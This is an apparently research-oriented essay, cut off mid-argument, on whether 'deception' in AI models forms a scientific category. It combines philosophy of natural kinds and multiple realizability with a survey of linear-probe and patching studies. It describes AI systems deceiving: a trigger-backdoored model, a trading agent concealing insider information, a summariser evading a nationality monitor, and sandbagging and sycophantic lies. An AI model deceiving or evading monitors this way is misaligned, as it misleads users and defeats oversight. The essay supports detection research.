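# Multiple realizability and real patterns as defences of AI safety categories that lack a shared mechanism

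## The question and the terms it is put in

AI safety researchers sort the behaviour of AI models under headings such as deception, sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them whatever the facts) and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by a route its designers did not intend). Interpretability researchers then look inside the models for whatever each heading names, assuming that there is one thing to find. If quite different mechanisms produce the cases under a heading, it might still be a good scientific category, one that lets people predict new cases from old ones. Or it might be a loose label like "weed", which covers plants that gardeners dislike but that have little else in common. Philosophers have long argued about the same problem, using pain, belief and memory as examples.

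Pacchiardi and colleagues fine-tuned a language model (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. Scheurer and colleagues had another model act as a stock-trading agent that receives an insider tip, can trade on it against company policy, and, if it does, has to tell its boss whether it had inside information. Suppose the first model gives Alice the wrong date for a battle, and the second tells its boss that there was no tip. Both outputs are likely to mislead the reader. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss both models in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They suspect that the Alice model only produces a trained response, without aiming to make Alice believe anything in particular. The trading agent's denial might come from something closer to a plan, in which the model represents what the boss knows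 and chooses its words to hide the tip. It might also come from the model playing a role set by its prompt, a possibility that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda take seriously. What makes the two outputs one kind of thing?

Even a single behaviour can raise the question. Farquhar and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, to train a model that summarises loan applications for another instance of the model, which decides on them. They biased the data so that favouring applicants of certain nationalities earned reward, and added a monitor that penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which avoided the monitor's penalty. Either a plan to conceal information or a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities would produce such summaries. Smith and colleagues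 think the reflex is more likely, given how narrow the training environment was, but that telling which it was would take further investigation.

### Lying and strategic deception

Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as "systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity" in order to bring about some outcome. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from lying, which on the usual philosophical account means making a false statement to someone without believing it. A footballer who feints to the left deceives without lying, and so does a witness who leaves out a crucial fact. A perfect lie detector would therefore miss a model that misled people by omission. A false sentence in a joke, a novel or a role-play is not a lie, and neither is an honest mistake, such as a model's wrong answer about an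 event that took place after its training data ends. Philosophers also tend to define deception as causing the false belief, whereas Smith and colleagues require only the attempt. Their definition suits safety work, where failed attempts are also worth knowing about.

The hard part is deciding whether a system is attempting anything. Smith and colleagues sort the cases by adapting a scale that Mitchell and Thompson drew up for animals. A stick insect's body misleads predators, but the insect does nothing and cannot stop. An opossum plays dead by instinct in response to a threat. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will come to think, and would play differently against an opponent who thought differently. Of these, only the bluff is strategic. The practical test is to vary what the other party believes and see whether the behaviour changes. A dog that whines at the door as if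 it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. If it whines in the same way to an owner who is plainly sceptical, that is some evidence that the owner's beliefs do not affect its behaviour.

By this standard the Alice model probably falls outside the category. Dropping it would make the category neater but would not show that the category is a good one. As the loan model illustrates, an observer often cannot tell from the output whether a case belongs in the category. The definition also does not guarantee that two systems that do try to mislead people use the same internal mechanism.

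Safety researchers care about this because they want to use the category of deception to detect cases that behaviour does not reveal. Developers can measure sycophancy in a model's behaviour and train against it, but a strategic deceiver that can tell when it is being tested might behave well throughout testing and badly afterwards. Researchers are therefore interested in a detector that reads the model's internal state. Smith and colleagues point out that a developer would want good evidence that the detector works before pausing a deployment because of it. But its builders can check it only on the cases of deception they already have, so its usefulness depends on whether it also works on cases that nobody has examined.

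### Which categories support predictions

The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked which categories permit that step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Nelson Goodman* explains his problem with two inferences that have the same logical form. Observing that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but observing that one man in a room is a third son doesn't support the claim that every man in the room is one. Copper is projectible, meaning that what people observe in some members of the category supports predictions about members they have not yet observed. "Man in this room" is not projectible, at least for birth order.

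Goodman then showed how hard it is to state the difference. He invented a predicate, "grue", with this definition for some future time t:

x is grue if and only if (x is examined before t and x is green) or (x is not examined before t and x is blue).

Every emerald examined before t is green, and so is also "grue" (green if examined before t, otherwise blue). These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalisations conflict about the next emerald, first examined after t. One objection to "grue" is that its definition mentions a time. Goodman replied by imagining speakers whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green). They would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and otherwise bleen, so for them the same objection would apply to "green".

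Goodman's own solution was that people project "green" because they have projected it so often before, a property he called entrenchment. "Deception" seems entrenched as a term for predicting people, since they have used it to predict one another for a very long time. It is disputed whether that history supports using the term to predict language models.

A problem close to grue arises in ordinary detector research. Suppose every deceptive transcript in a labelled set comes from a model playing a character, and every honest one from a model speaking as itself. "Deceptive" and "playing a character" then fit the labels equally well, though they would differ on a transcript in which a model deceives while speaking as itself. More transcripts of the same sort would not help to distinguish the two descriptions.

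### Kinds and the mechanisms behind them

Many philosophers of science have wanted an answer that depends more on the world and less on the history of words. They say that projectible categories are natural kinds, which group things by a real similarity, so learning about some members tells us about others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts water, dogs and hurricanes with the class of round and green things. You can predict a great deal about something from knowing that it is a dog, but not from knowing that it is round and green.

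Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, finds in John Locke the classic reason why similarity of that kind should involve underlying structure. Suppose that every tested sample of some substance K shows a power P because of its microstructure. This gives us reason to expect P in the next sample only if we have reason to think its microstructure is relevantly similar. If people drew the boundary of K arbitrarily, we have no such reason, and the prediction is no better than a guess. The worry about deception detectors is the same, with mechanisms in place of microstructures and deceptive outputs in place of samples.

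Boyd thought that a natural kind could lack a strict definition. Many useful categories are clusters, whose members each have most of a set of properties that tend to occur together. Ian Hacking had objected that people's habits of classification, not nature, hold such a cluster together. Boyd replied that in the good cases something in the world keeps the properties together, and he called it a homeostatic mechanism, on the model of the processes that keep a body's temperature steady. He left the notion loose. According to *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (Onishi and Serpico 2021), the mechanism may have one cause or several, and it may lie inside or outside the system. This looseness could matter for deception. If training regularly rewards convincing falsehoods, the training process might keep a cluster of deceptive behaviours together, even across models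 whose internals differ.

Other philosophers wanted something stricter, and took a mechanism to be a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce a behaviour. This reading comes with a rule that schizophrenia should be split into two disorders if it turns out to rest on two kinds of mechanism, and that major and minor depression should be lumped together if they turn out to rest on one. *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (Craver, 2009) argued that nature alone does not settle how to apply this rule. As Onishi and Serpico reconstruct the argument, somebody has to decide where a mechanism ends and its surroundings begin, and how much detail to include when comparing two mechanisms. Causes and symptoms also don't correspond one to one. The same cluster of symptoms in HIV infection can have different causal histories, while in tertiary syphilis one causal history can lead to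 different clusters, so the classification depends on which stage the investigator attends to. Someone interested in prevention may reasonably divide the cases differently from someone interested in treatment.

The rule to split has exceptions too. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, notes that either of a person's kidneys can fail without the other, yet nobody concludes that there are two kinds of blood-filtering. He suggests that people will split a category only if they can also tell the cases apart by what triggers them or how they arose. The Alice model and the trading agent would pass that test, since a name triggers the Alice model's falsehoods and a boss's question triggers the trading agent's, and only the Alice model was specially trained to produce them.

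Some philosophers argue that kinds don't require mechanisms. Matthew Slater pointed out that elementary particles and chemical species have stable clusters of properties although no homeostatic mechanism plausibly maintains them, and he proposed that this stability is enough for a kind. Onishi and Serpico reply that some scientific inferences make sense only if one considers the underlying process, so stability alone cannot explain them.

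### Levels of description and the insides of a model

Two systems can share a mechanism under one description but not under another. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a cash register and the three levels of analysis that David Marr proposed for studying the brain. At the computational level, the register adds. The algorithmic level describes how it adds, for example by working through decimal digits from the right and carrying. The implementation level describes its physical parts, such as gears or a silicon circuit. A brass register and a phone can follow the same algorithm with no physical part in common, and two phones of the same make can run different algorithms.

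A language model can be described at four levels. Behaviour is what the model outputs for each input. An intentional description adds beliefs and aims, for example that the loan model wants the reward, believes the monitor is looking for mentions of nationality, and so words its summaries to avoid them. An algorithm is the steps that lead from the application to the summary. Hardware is whatever carries out those steps, and interpretability researchers usually take this to be the network's units and layers rather than the chips.

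The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Smith and colleagues adopt a pragmatic version, in which a system has a belief to the extent that modelling it as an agent with that belief predicts what it does. They also explain why this is harder with language models than with animals. An observer can usually assume that a dog wants food, and then infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the aims and the beliefs are in doubt, and many different pairs of them would fit the same output.

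Descriptions below the intentional level use the terms activation, direction, feature and circuit. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old ones. The numbers at a given layer for a given text are the activations. A list of 4,000 numbers is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed proportion in which the numbers can change together. A feature is something meaningful that a model represents, such as an edge in a picture or the Golden Gate Bridge. A common working hypothesis is that features correspond to directions involving many of these numbers. A circuit is a set of features that the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) connect into a computation.

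Williams and colleagues complain that researchers use "feature" both for the item inside the model, which philosophers call the vehicle, and for what the item represents, its content. Vehicle and content are easy to confuse in the case of deception. Two models might represent the same content, that a statement is false, with quite different vehicles, and a tool built around one model's vehicle would be useless on the other model.

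The tool that researchers most often propose for detecting deception is a probe, a simple classifier that they train on activations to predict a label such as "honest" or "deceptive". A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are activations, and the researchers fit the w's and the constant b to texts they have already labelled. A text counts as deceptive if its score passes some threshold.

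Researchers often grade a probe by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive text scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. If three deceptive texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the deceptive text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUC on one set of texts does not explain why the scores separate. The probe may have picked up something the model uses to deceive, a by-product of deception, or an accident of how the researchers collected the texts, as with the transcripts in which every deceiver was playing a character.

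### Three ways to define the category

"Deception" can name a behavioural, functional or intentional-stance category, and a model can fit one without fitting the others.

On a behavioural definition, a model deceives if it regularly gives answers that predictably leave users with false beliefs, whatever goes on inside it. The Alice model easily meets this definition. Williams and colleagues object that the definition is poorly suited to finding deception in a model's internals, because that project assumes that internal states matter to whether the model is deceiving.

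A functional definition identifies an internal state by its causes, its effects and its links to other internal states, not by what it consists of. For example, we might say a model is in a deceptive state if the state arises because the model represents some advantage in a person believing a falsehood, combines with a representation of what that person already knows, and leads to a statement chosen to fit that knowledge. If the Alice model has only a link from a name to a wrong answer, it has no such state.

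An intentional-stance definition depends on what predicts the model's behaviour, including in situations that have not come up. If Alice says she has already looked up the right answer, an agent trying to deceive her would have to try something else. A model that is only giving a trained response would repeat the wrong answer, so attributing an aim to deceive to it would not help predict what it does.

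A functional definition requires real internal states that stand in the right causal relations, so an interpretability researcher could in principle check for them. An intentional-stance definition requires only that the description predict the agent's behaviour. The two are easy to confuse, and Smith and colleagues come close to doing so when they call their view of belief "functional or interpretational", though for many purposes the difference does not matter. They contrast their view with representationalism, on which an agent has a belief only if some internal structure, perhaps a sentence in a language of thought, stands for what it believes. They also allow that an agent might fit an intentional description well without having an easily accessible internal representation to match.

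### The argument against the category

With these terms in place, the challenge to deception as a scientific category takes four lines.

1. A category belongs in science only if it is projectible.
2. A category is projectible only if its members share a relevant mechanism.
3. The cases of deception in AI models share no relevant mechanism.
4. So deception in AI models is not a scientific category.

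The argument is valid. Premises 2 and 3 together imply that deception is not projectible, and premise 1 then yields the conclusion. Anyone who wants to keep the category must therefore reject a premise.

Premise 1 is the least disputed. A category can be useful even if it supports few predictions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of "things to take from one's home during a fire". A company could likewise forbid its models to deceive without assuming that all deceptions are alike. But a detector that has to work on unseen cases needs a category that supports predictions about them.

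Locke's reasoning supports Premise 2, and Smith and colleagues hold a very similar view. They write that we can expect a detector to generalise beyond its training examples only if there are consistent mechanisms "at some level". They apply this to interrogating people as well as to probing models, since interrogation works, to the extent that it does, because liars tend to be under more stress. The phrase "at some level" can be read in many ways.

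The two main defences of the category both deny premise 2, but on different grounds. Defenders of multiple realizability say that deception is a functional kind, defined by a role that many different mechanisms can fill, and that the role itself supports predictions about whatever fills it. Jaegwon Kim tries to restore the premise by objecting that a category with mixed realizers is not projectible. Those who treat deception as a real pattern start from the intentional stance. They say that a regularity in behaviour can support predictions whatever produces it, so its instances need not share an internal state, even one defined by its role. Eliminativists accept all three premises and therefore the conclusion that researchers should drop the category or split it into smaller ones that have their own mechanisms.

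Premise 3 is largely a matter of fact. Smith and colleagues call the existence of consistent mechanisms an empirical question, and say that by default they expect the simpler forms of deception to run on separate, bespoke ones. But Craver's point about carving mechanisms applies here too. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single true decomposition, and they cite sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into features and find more or fewer of them depending on the experimenter's settings. Someone who wanted to save the category could describe the models more coarsely until the Alice model and the trading agent shared a mechanism. At a coarse enough level, any two language models share one, since both pass activations through layers. But that mechanism also produces their honest answers, so it cannot help anyone predict which answers will be deceptive. A relevant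 mechanism must be at work when a model deceives and absent, or at work differently, when it does not.

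## How far the forms of deception share an internal signature

Premise 3 in the argument above is that cases of deception in AI models share no relevant mechanism. Researchers have mostly tested it indirectly, by training a probe on one kind of deception and trying it on another. Whether the probe still works is inconclusive evidence of whether the two kinds have something in common inside the model, and by late 2026 there were results for and against the premise.

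### How researchers train a deception probe

Much of this work follows a recipe from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues' *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe their version of it in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*:

1. Collect about 200 short factual statements, some true and some false, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
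2. Enter each statement twice as though the model had written it. The first time, put a system prompt (instructions that precede the conversation) in front of it, telling the model to pretend to be an honest person. The second time, tell it to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. At one layer, record the activations for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the statement. Leave out the last five tokens and average the rest.
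4. Fit a linear classifier that predicts from these averages which of the two prompts came first.
5. Apply the classifier to replies that the model writes itself in other situations, and treat a high score as a sign of deception.

Leaving out the last tokens matters because "The blue whale is the" is not yet true or false. The words are also the same under both prompts, so the classifier can use only the prompt's effect on the model's internal state. Natarajan and colleagues interpret that effect as an intention to deceive. Since the training data contain no lie that the model chose to tell, a more cautious interpretation is that the effect is whatever changes when someone tells a model to play a deceptive person.

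The original probe scored an AUC above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an ability test). But it also gave high scores to some honest replies, and later researchers found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive.

### One probe or many

Natarajan and colleagues tested which choices in training a probe most affect its performance. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, varying the pair of prompts, the set of facts, the tokens they averaged and the layer. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Meta's larger Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

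They then wrote prompt pairs for 16 types of deception, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe from the generic honest-or-deceptive pair had a mean AUC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen using a few held-out examples, reached 0.721. When they picked the best type-specific probe for each dataset after seeing the results, the mean rose to 0.797.

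The gain from using a specific probe varied widely between datasets. On a game in which the model tries to convince the user of something false, the generic probe scored 0.984 and the best specific probe scored 0.985. On a dataset in which prompts press the model to lie about facts it knows, the generic probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, and a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. In one item from that dataset, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who is asked about known faults in the 737 MAX. The generic probe marked a truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because it responded to the mismatch between the answer and the role.

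Choosing the best probe after seeing the scores exaggerates the benefit of matching, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. Natarajan and colleagues checked for this by choosing a probe on one half of each dataset and testing it on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, against 6.25% by chance. They also generated new test sets for the 16 types. The matching probe beat the generic one on 12 of them but ranked among the top three on only eight.

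The scores of Natarajan and colleagues' 16 probes fell into four groups, one of which contained only the probe for invented sources. The researchers concede that their probes partly pick up a shared signal of deceptive intent. Their results therefore fit a few overlapping signals better than 16 separate ones.

A probe trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Something in the activations clearly separates honest from deceptive replies within each dataset, but it may not be deception. In the transcripts where every deceiver was playing a character, for example, the probe could have detected the role-play instead.

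### A failure that depended on layer and wording

The most striking failures come from *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies by four open-weight models, in seven datasets. In the hardest dataset, a model is asked whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question, such as one about biological weapons, and it lies if it denies knowledge it has shown elsewhere. On Llama 3.3 70B, an instruction-pair probe scored 0.12, meaning it usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

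Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found the same pattern in another model, Mistral Small 3.1 24B. They tried six kinds of probe at two depths, and 11 of the 12 scores on this dataset were between 0.12 and 0.19. Yet a probe trained on half of the dataset scored about 0.95 on the other half. They also varied the type of lie in the training data. No single type (fabrication, omission or exaggeration) was best everywhere, and a mixture of all three was never best. They conclude that a model represents denying hazardous knowledge in the opposite way from a plain fabrication.

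That conclusion goes too far, because the apparent reversal depends on the layer, at least in Llama. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B using the benchmark's recipe and read it at two layers. On the hazardous-knowledge dataset, it scored 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40, the middle of the model. This fits the finding in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) that the direction separating true from false statements changes with the layer, the type of task and the model's instructions.

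The 0.936 is no more trustworthy as evidence about lying. Of the 139 lies that Llama told in this dataset, 125 deny knowing the answer, compared with only 135 of its 2,000 honest replies. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUC of 0.916 without reading any activations. A probe that responds to the wording of a denial could therefore get a very high or very low AUC, depending on whether denials raise or lower its score. The probe that scored 0.936 also caught none of the lies at a threshold that flags 1% of replies to ordinary requests.

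### Signals that carry over

A probe's failure to transfer from one kind of deception to another is weak evidence that the two have nothing in common. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) show this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on five types of truth, such as definitions, empirical facts and facts within fiction. Each probe worked well on the other types but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model dropped its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A single probe trained on all of these together did well on each of them, so a shared direction existed even though training on the narrower sets had not found it.

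But finding such a direction does not prove that the model has a single signal. Suppose that one direction marks only false claims about geography and another marks only flattering lies. A probe that adds the two scores will detect both kinds, though nothing in the model connects them. Ying and colleagues suspect something like this. When they pushed a smaller Llama model's activations along each direction, most of the specific directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it.

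Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for the part of a probe's training data that carries over to other forms of deception. They kept the top 100 principal components of Llama 3.1 8B's activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. A probe trained on role-played deception scored 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading, 0.874 on denials of the trading under questioning and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then restricted the probe to the components that helped most on each target. Eight components were enough for the denials, while the score rose to 0.929 on the reports with 15 components on average and to 0.832 on sandbagging with 14.

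This is partial evidence of a small common core, because the probe's weights still came only from role-play. However, Yoo and Skapars chose its components using labelled examples from each target, and only five components appeared on more than one target's list. When they had a language model choose the components from descriptions, with no target data, the probe scored 0.881 on the insider-trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging. They studied one model and one source of training data, and did not test whether the components affect what the model does.

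The boldest claim of unity is that deception has a shared signature across different models. Activations in two model families are lists of different lengths with no common meaning, so a probe trained on one family cannot be applied directly to the other. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) therefore gave every model the same 48 neutral prompts and described each new activation by its similarity to the activations from those prompts. Nyoma then trained probes on instructed lies in one model and tested them on another. The models came from the Qwen, Phi and SmolLM families and had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The mean AUC was 0.933, and it was 0.821 when the test lies also came from a different set-up, a bluffing game instead of a role-play.

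The role-play lies all used one template and the honest answers followed short, direct questions, so the first figure may partly measure the template. The second figure is harder to explain this way, though both set-ups still tell the model to mislead. The lie prompts were also longer, which is a further problem. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM held up at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer involving Phi collapsed or reversed. Nyoma leaves open whether length had driven the earlier Phi result or the padding disrupted that model.

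*Rift* also includes a test relevant to the Alice model. Nyoma trained one version of GPT-2 to give correct answers normally and wrong answers after a trigger word, and another to give the same wrong answers all the time. When triggered, the first version's activations were spread over more directions, and the share outside the eight strongest was more than twice as large as in the second. Nyoma takes this as a sign of conflict between the answer and the model's knowledge. But only the first version's prompts contained the trigger word, which could account for some of the gap.

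### Deception that nobody asked for

Nearly all of these probes are trained on instructed deception, but safety researchers worry most about models that deceive without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the two in Llama 3.1 70B. In the spontaneous cases, the scenario gave the model a reason to mislead someone but did not instruct it to.

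Luikham first computed a direction for each setting by subtracting the average activation for honest replies from the average for deceptive ones. The cosine between the two settings' directions was 0.519 for fabrications and 0.435 for omissions, against about 0.011 by chance. A cosine of 1 would mean the directions were identical and 0 that they were perpendicular, so they have a good deal in common but are far from identical.

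Probes trained on spontaneous deception classified 98% of instructed cases correctly (averaging the rates for honest and deceptive replies). Probes trained on instructed deception reached at best 89% on spontaneous cases, close to the 93% reached by a probe trained on spontaneous cases. But when the probes also had to name the type of deception, those trained on instructed cases recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Those trained on spontaneous cases still recognised 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions. A lack of any shared signal would not explain why transfer failed in only one direction. Instructed examples may be so easy to tell apart that a probe learns features peculiar to them.

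Luikham also intervened on the model by subtracting directions while it was replying. Subtracting the instructed direction turned 97% of the model's spontaneous fabrications into replies that a judge model scored as honest. Subtracting the spontaneous direction did so for 86%, and subtracting random directions for 35%. The number of fabrications was small, but the large gap from random directions suggests that something common to both settings affects what the model says.

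The directions that worked best for steering came from the last token of the prompt, even though a probe there could barely detect spontaneous deception (an AUC of 0.604). Nyoma's direction, by contrast, identified lies well but never produced a coherent lie in eight attempts at adding it to an honest run, and never restored the truth when subtracted from a deceptive one.

### From a correlate to a mechanism

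A probe finds a correlate of deception. An internal state is part of the mechanism only if it also helps produce the deceptive reply, and a good probe score cannot establish that. For example, a model told to lie may start to write in a different style, and a probe that responds to the style would detect the lie without identifying its cause.

Al Zami and colleagues show how large this problem can be. They had models play deceptive and honest characters and used the difference between the average activations as a "persona direction". On Llama 3.3 70B, the best version of their method averaged an AUC of 0.916 across kinds of lie, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes trained on one dataset and tested on others. The Llama result suggests a common signal, though the method failed on Qwen 2.5 72B. To hold the wording fixed, they also compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that all read "I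 do not know the answer." On this test, their three main persona directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721, no better than the highest-scoring random directions, which reached 0.733.

They also built a "knowledge direction" from questions the model can answer and questions nobody can, following each with the same scripted denial. It scored 0.793 on the identical replies. It also beat random directions on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, for which they had only 34 lies. An ordinary instruction-pair probe at the same layer of Llama did about as well, at 0.779, so wording does not explain everything that such probes pick up. But the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so other explanations remain possible. Even if the direction does track whether the model can answer the question, that would not distinguish lies from honest answers, since the model can answer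 the question in both cases. Al Zami and colleagues say that neither finding shows how a model produces a lie.

To find what causes a model to lie, researchers have to change something inside it. In activation patching, as *Representations in Motion* (2026) describes it, they take an honest run, replace one component's activations with their average from lying runs, and see whether the answer changes. The components are usually attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. A cruder method is to set a head's output to zero. With this method, *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports that a few of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B contribute strongly to lying, while most contribute very little.

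In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for shared mechanisms by ranking the attention heads in each of twelve open-weight models twice, first by how strongly they respond to a user's false belief and then by how strongly they respond to a false statement on its own. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings. Pandey traced the connections between heads most fully in Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4. In both models, the connections had nearly the same effects in sycophancy, judging facts and instructed lying, with correlations above 0.97.

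This is causal evidence that the forms share a component, though not necessarily one specific to deception. Pandey uses "lying" for an internal signal that separates true from false assertions, and makes no claim about intent. When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, the model agreed with users' false beliefs 81% of the time instead of 28%, while its accuracy in judging facts barely changed. The heads seem to help the model act on its recognition of an error when a user presses it to agree. They carry the signal both when the model honestly judges a statement and when it gives in to a user. So they are involved in several kinds of falsehood, but do not obviously meet the earlier requirement that a relevant mechanism be absent, or work differently, when a model is honest.

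Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, come closer to strategic deception. They put four reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they act, into five situations that reward deception without requesting it: a card game, guiding someone through a maze, giving investment advice, selling a used car and negotiating a job offer. For each of many points in the written reasoning, they kept the text so far, had the model continue from there 50 times, and calculated:

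deception rate = deceptive continuations / all continuations

A sentence counts as a commitment to deceive if it raises the rate by more than 0.3, say from 0.2 to 0.6. In every model, patching fewer than 10% of the attention heads, selected for their role in these commitments in one situation, also suppressed deceptive commitments in the others. The words that signalled a commitment in one situation were poor signals in the others, so shared phrasing is unlikely to explain the result.

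This result is the strongest evidence here against premise 3, but it has weak points. Between 16% and 58% of deceptive traces, depending on the model, contained such a jump, so the finding may not extend to deception that builds up gradually. The maze guide counts as deceptive whenever it recommends a move off the shortest path, which a poor navigator might do by mistake, and whether such test cases are truly deceptive is disputed. Patching heads that help a model settle on any course of action would also suppress deceptive commitments, so it matters whether the same patch leaves honest decisions unchanged.

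### How well premise 3 stands

The evidence does not support premise 3 as worded. Within one model, different forms of deception often have overlapping signatures, and steering experiments by Luikham and patching experiments by Merrill and Srivastava suggest that some of the overlap helps produce the behaviour. The failures of transfer that seem to support the premise often have other explanations, such as the layer, the training examples or the wording of the replies.

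The evidence much better supports the weaker claim that no signature found so far reliably picks out every form of deception without also flagging honest replies. That is a good practical reason to consider separate detectors for separate types, but it does not show that the types lack a common mechanism. The best causal evidence also comes from comparisons within one model. There is little evidence across models beyond Nyoma's probes on three small ones, and none of these experiments compares a trained reflex like the Alice model's with a plan like the one the trading agent may have had. Premise 3 could easily be true of that pair, though this may also depend on how finely one divides mechanisms, which is a question about realizers and roles. For deception in general, premise 3 is an open empirical claim that currently looks too strong.

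## Pain and the idea of one role filled by many mechanisms

Even if premise 3 is true, deception could still be a scientific category if premise 2 is false and such categories don't need a shared mechanism. The best-known reasons for doubting premise 2 come from a debate about pain. In the 1950s and 1960s, identity theorists held that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, much as water is H₂O. Their usual example was pain, which they identified with the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre.

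### Putnam's argument from the octopus

Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, thought the identity theory very unlikely to be true. For pain, the theory requires a physical-chemical state that every creature in pain is in and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, so their very different brains would all have to be capable of that state, as would the brain of any extraterrestrial that can suffer. Putnam conceded that such different creatures might share a state, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals have nearly the same structure although they evolved separately and from different kinds of cells. But the theory covered every psychological state, so a single exception would refute it. Putnam thought hunger was probably an exception, with different physical correlates in octopuses and mammals.

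The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* puts the argument in premise form:

1. Distinct physical kinds can realize at least some mental kinds.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realize a mental kind, then that mental kind is not identical to any one of them.
3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

An identity theorist could reply that "octopus state or mammal state" is a single physical state. Putnam dismissed this reply as ad hoc, though Jaegwon Kim later based an objection to multiple realizability on such disjunctions.

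Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He pictured an organism as a machine with a table of instructions. For each internal state and sensory input, the table gives the probabilities of the possible next states and movements. For example, if the organism is in state 1 and its skin sensors signal a burn, it might go to state 2 and pull the limb away with probability 0.9. The table doesn't specify what state 2 is made of. For Putnam, to be in pain is to be in a state that has the right role in such a table. Among other things, the state must be caused by signals from damage sensors and rank very low in the organism's preferences.

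Putnam supported this by arguing that similar behaviour in two systems is a reason to suspect similar functional organisation, and a much weaker reason to suspect physical similarity. The same reasoning would apply to two language models that mislead people in similar ways. But Putnam also noticed that some of the similarity comes from how people identify the states. Nobody would call an animal thirsty unless it tried to drink and stopped when it had had enough. Likewise, if researchers call a model deceptive only when it tailors its falsehoods to what the listener knows, they can't then present that tailoring as a discovery about deceptive models.

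### Fodor on laws that no physical kind matches

Putnam's conclusion leaves open whether pain is projectible, meaning whether findings about some cases of pain can be expected to hold for others. "Weed", for example, also isn't identical to any one species of plant, and it is a poor category for botany. Jerry Fodor went further than Putnam, arguing that a category can support laws even though its members have nothing interesting in common physically.

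Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, wrote about every science other than physics. Suppose that one of these sciences has a law that S₁ events bring about S₂ events. Fodor's opponents thought that physics could take over the law with the help of two "bridge laws", which match each term with a physical kind:

S₁ ↔ P₁ and S₂ ↔ P₂, where it is a law of physics that P₁ → P₂

Fodor's main example was Gresham's law. When two coins have the same face value but different amounts of precious metal, people spend the one with less and hoard the one with more. The law is about monetary exchanges, which can involve strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. The only physical description that covers them all is a long list of the form "P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ". Fodor thought it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if that list matched a natural kind in physics. But if economists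 treated each physical form of money as a separate kind, they would have no general law to state.

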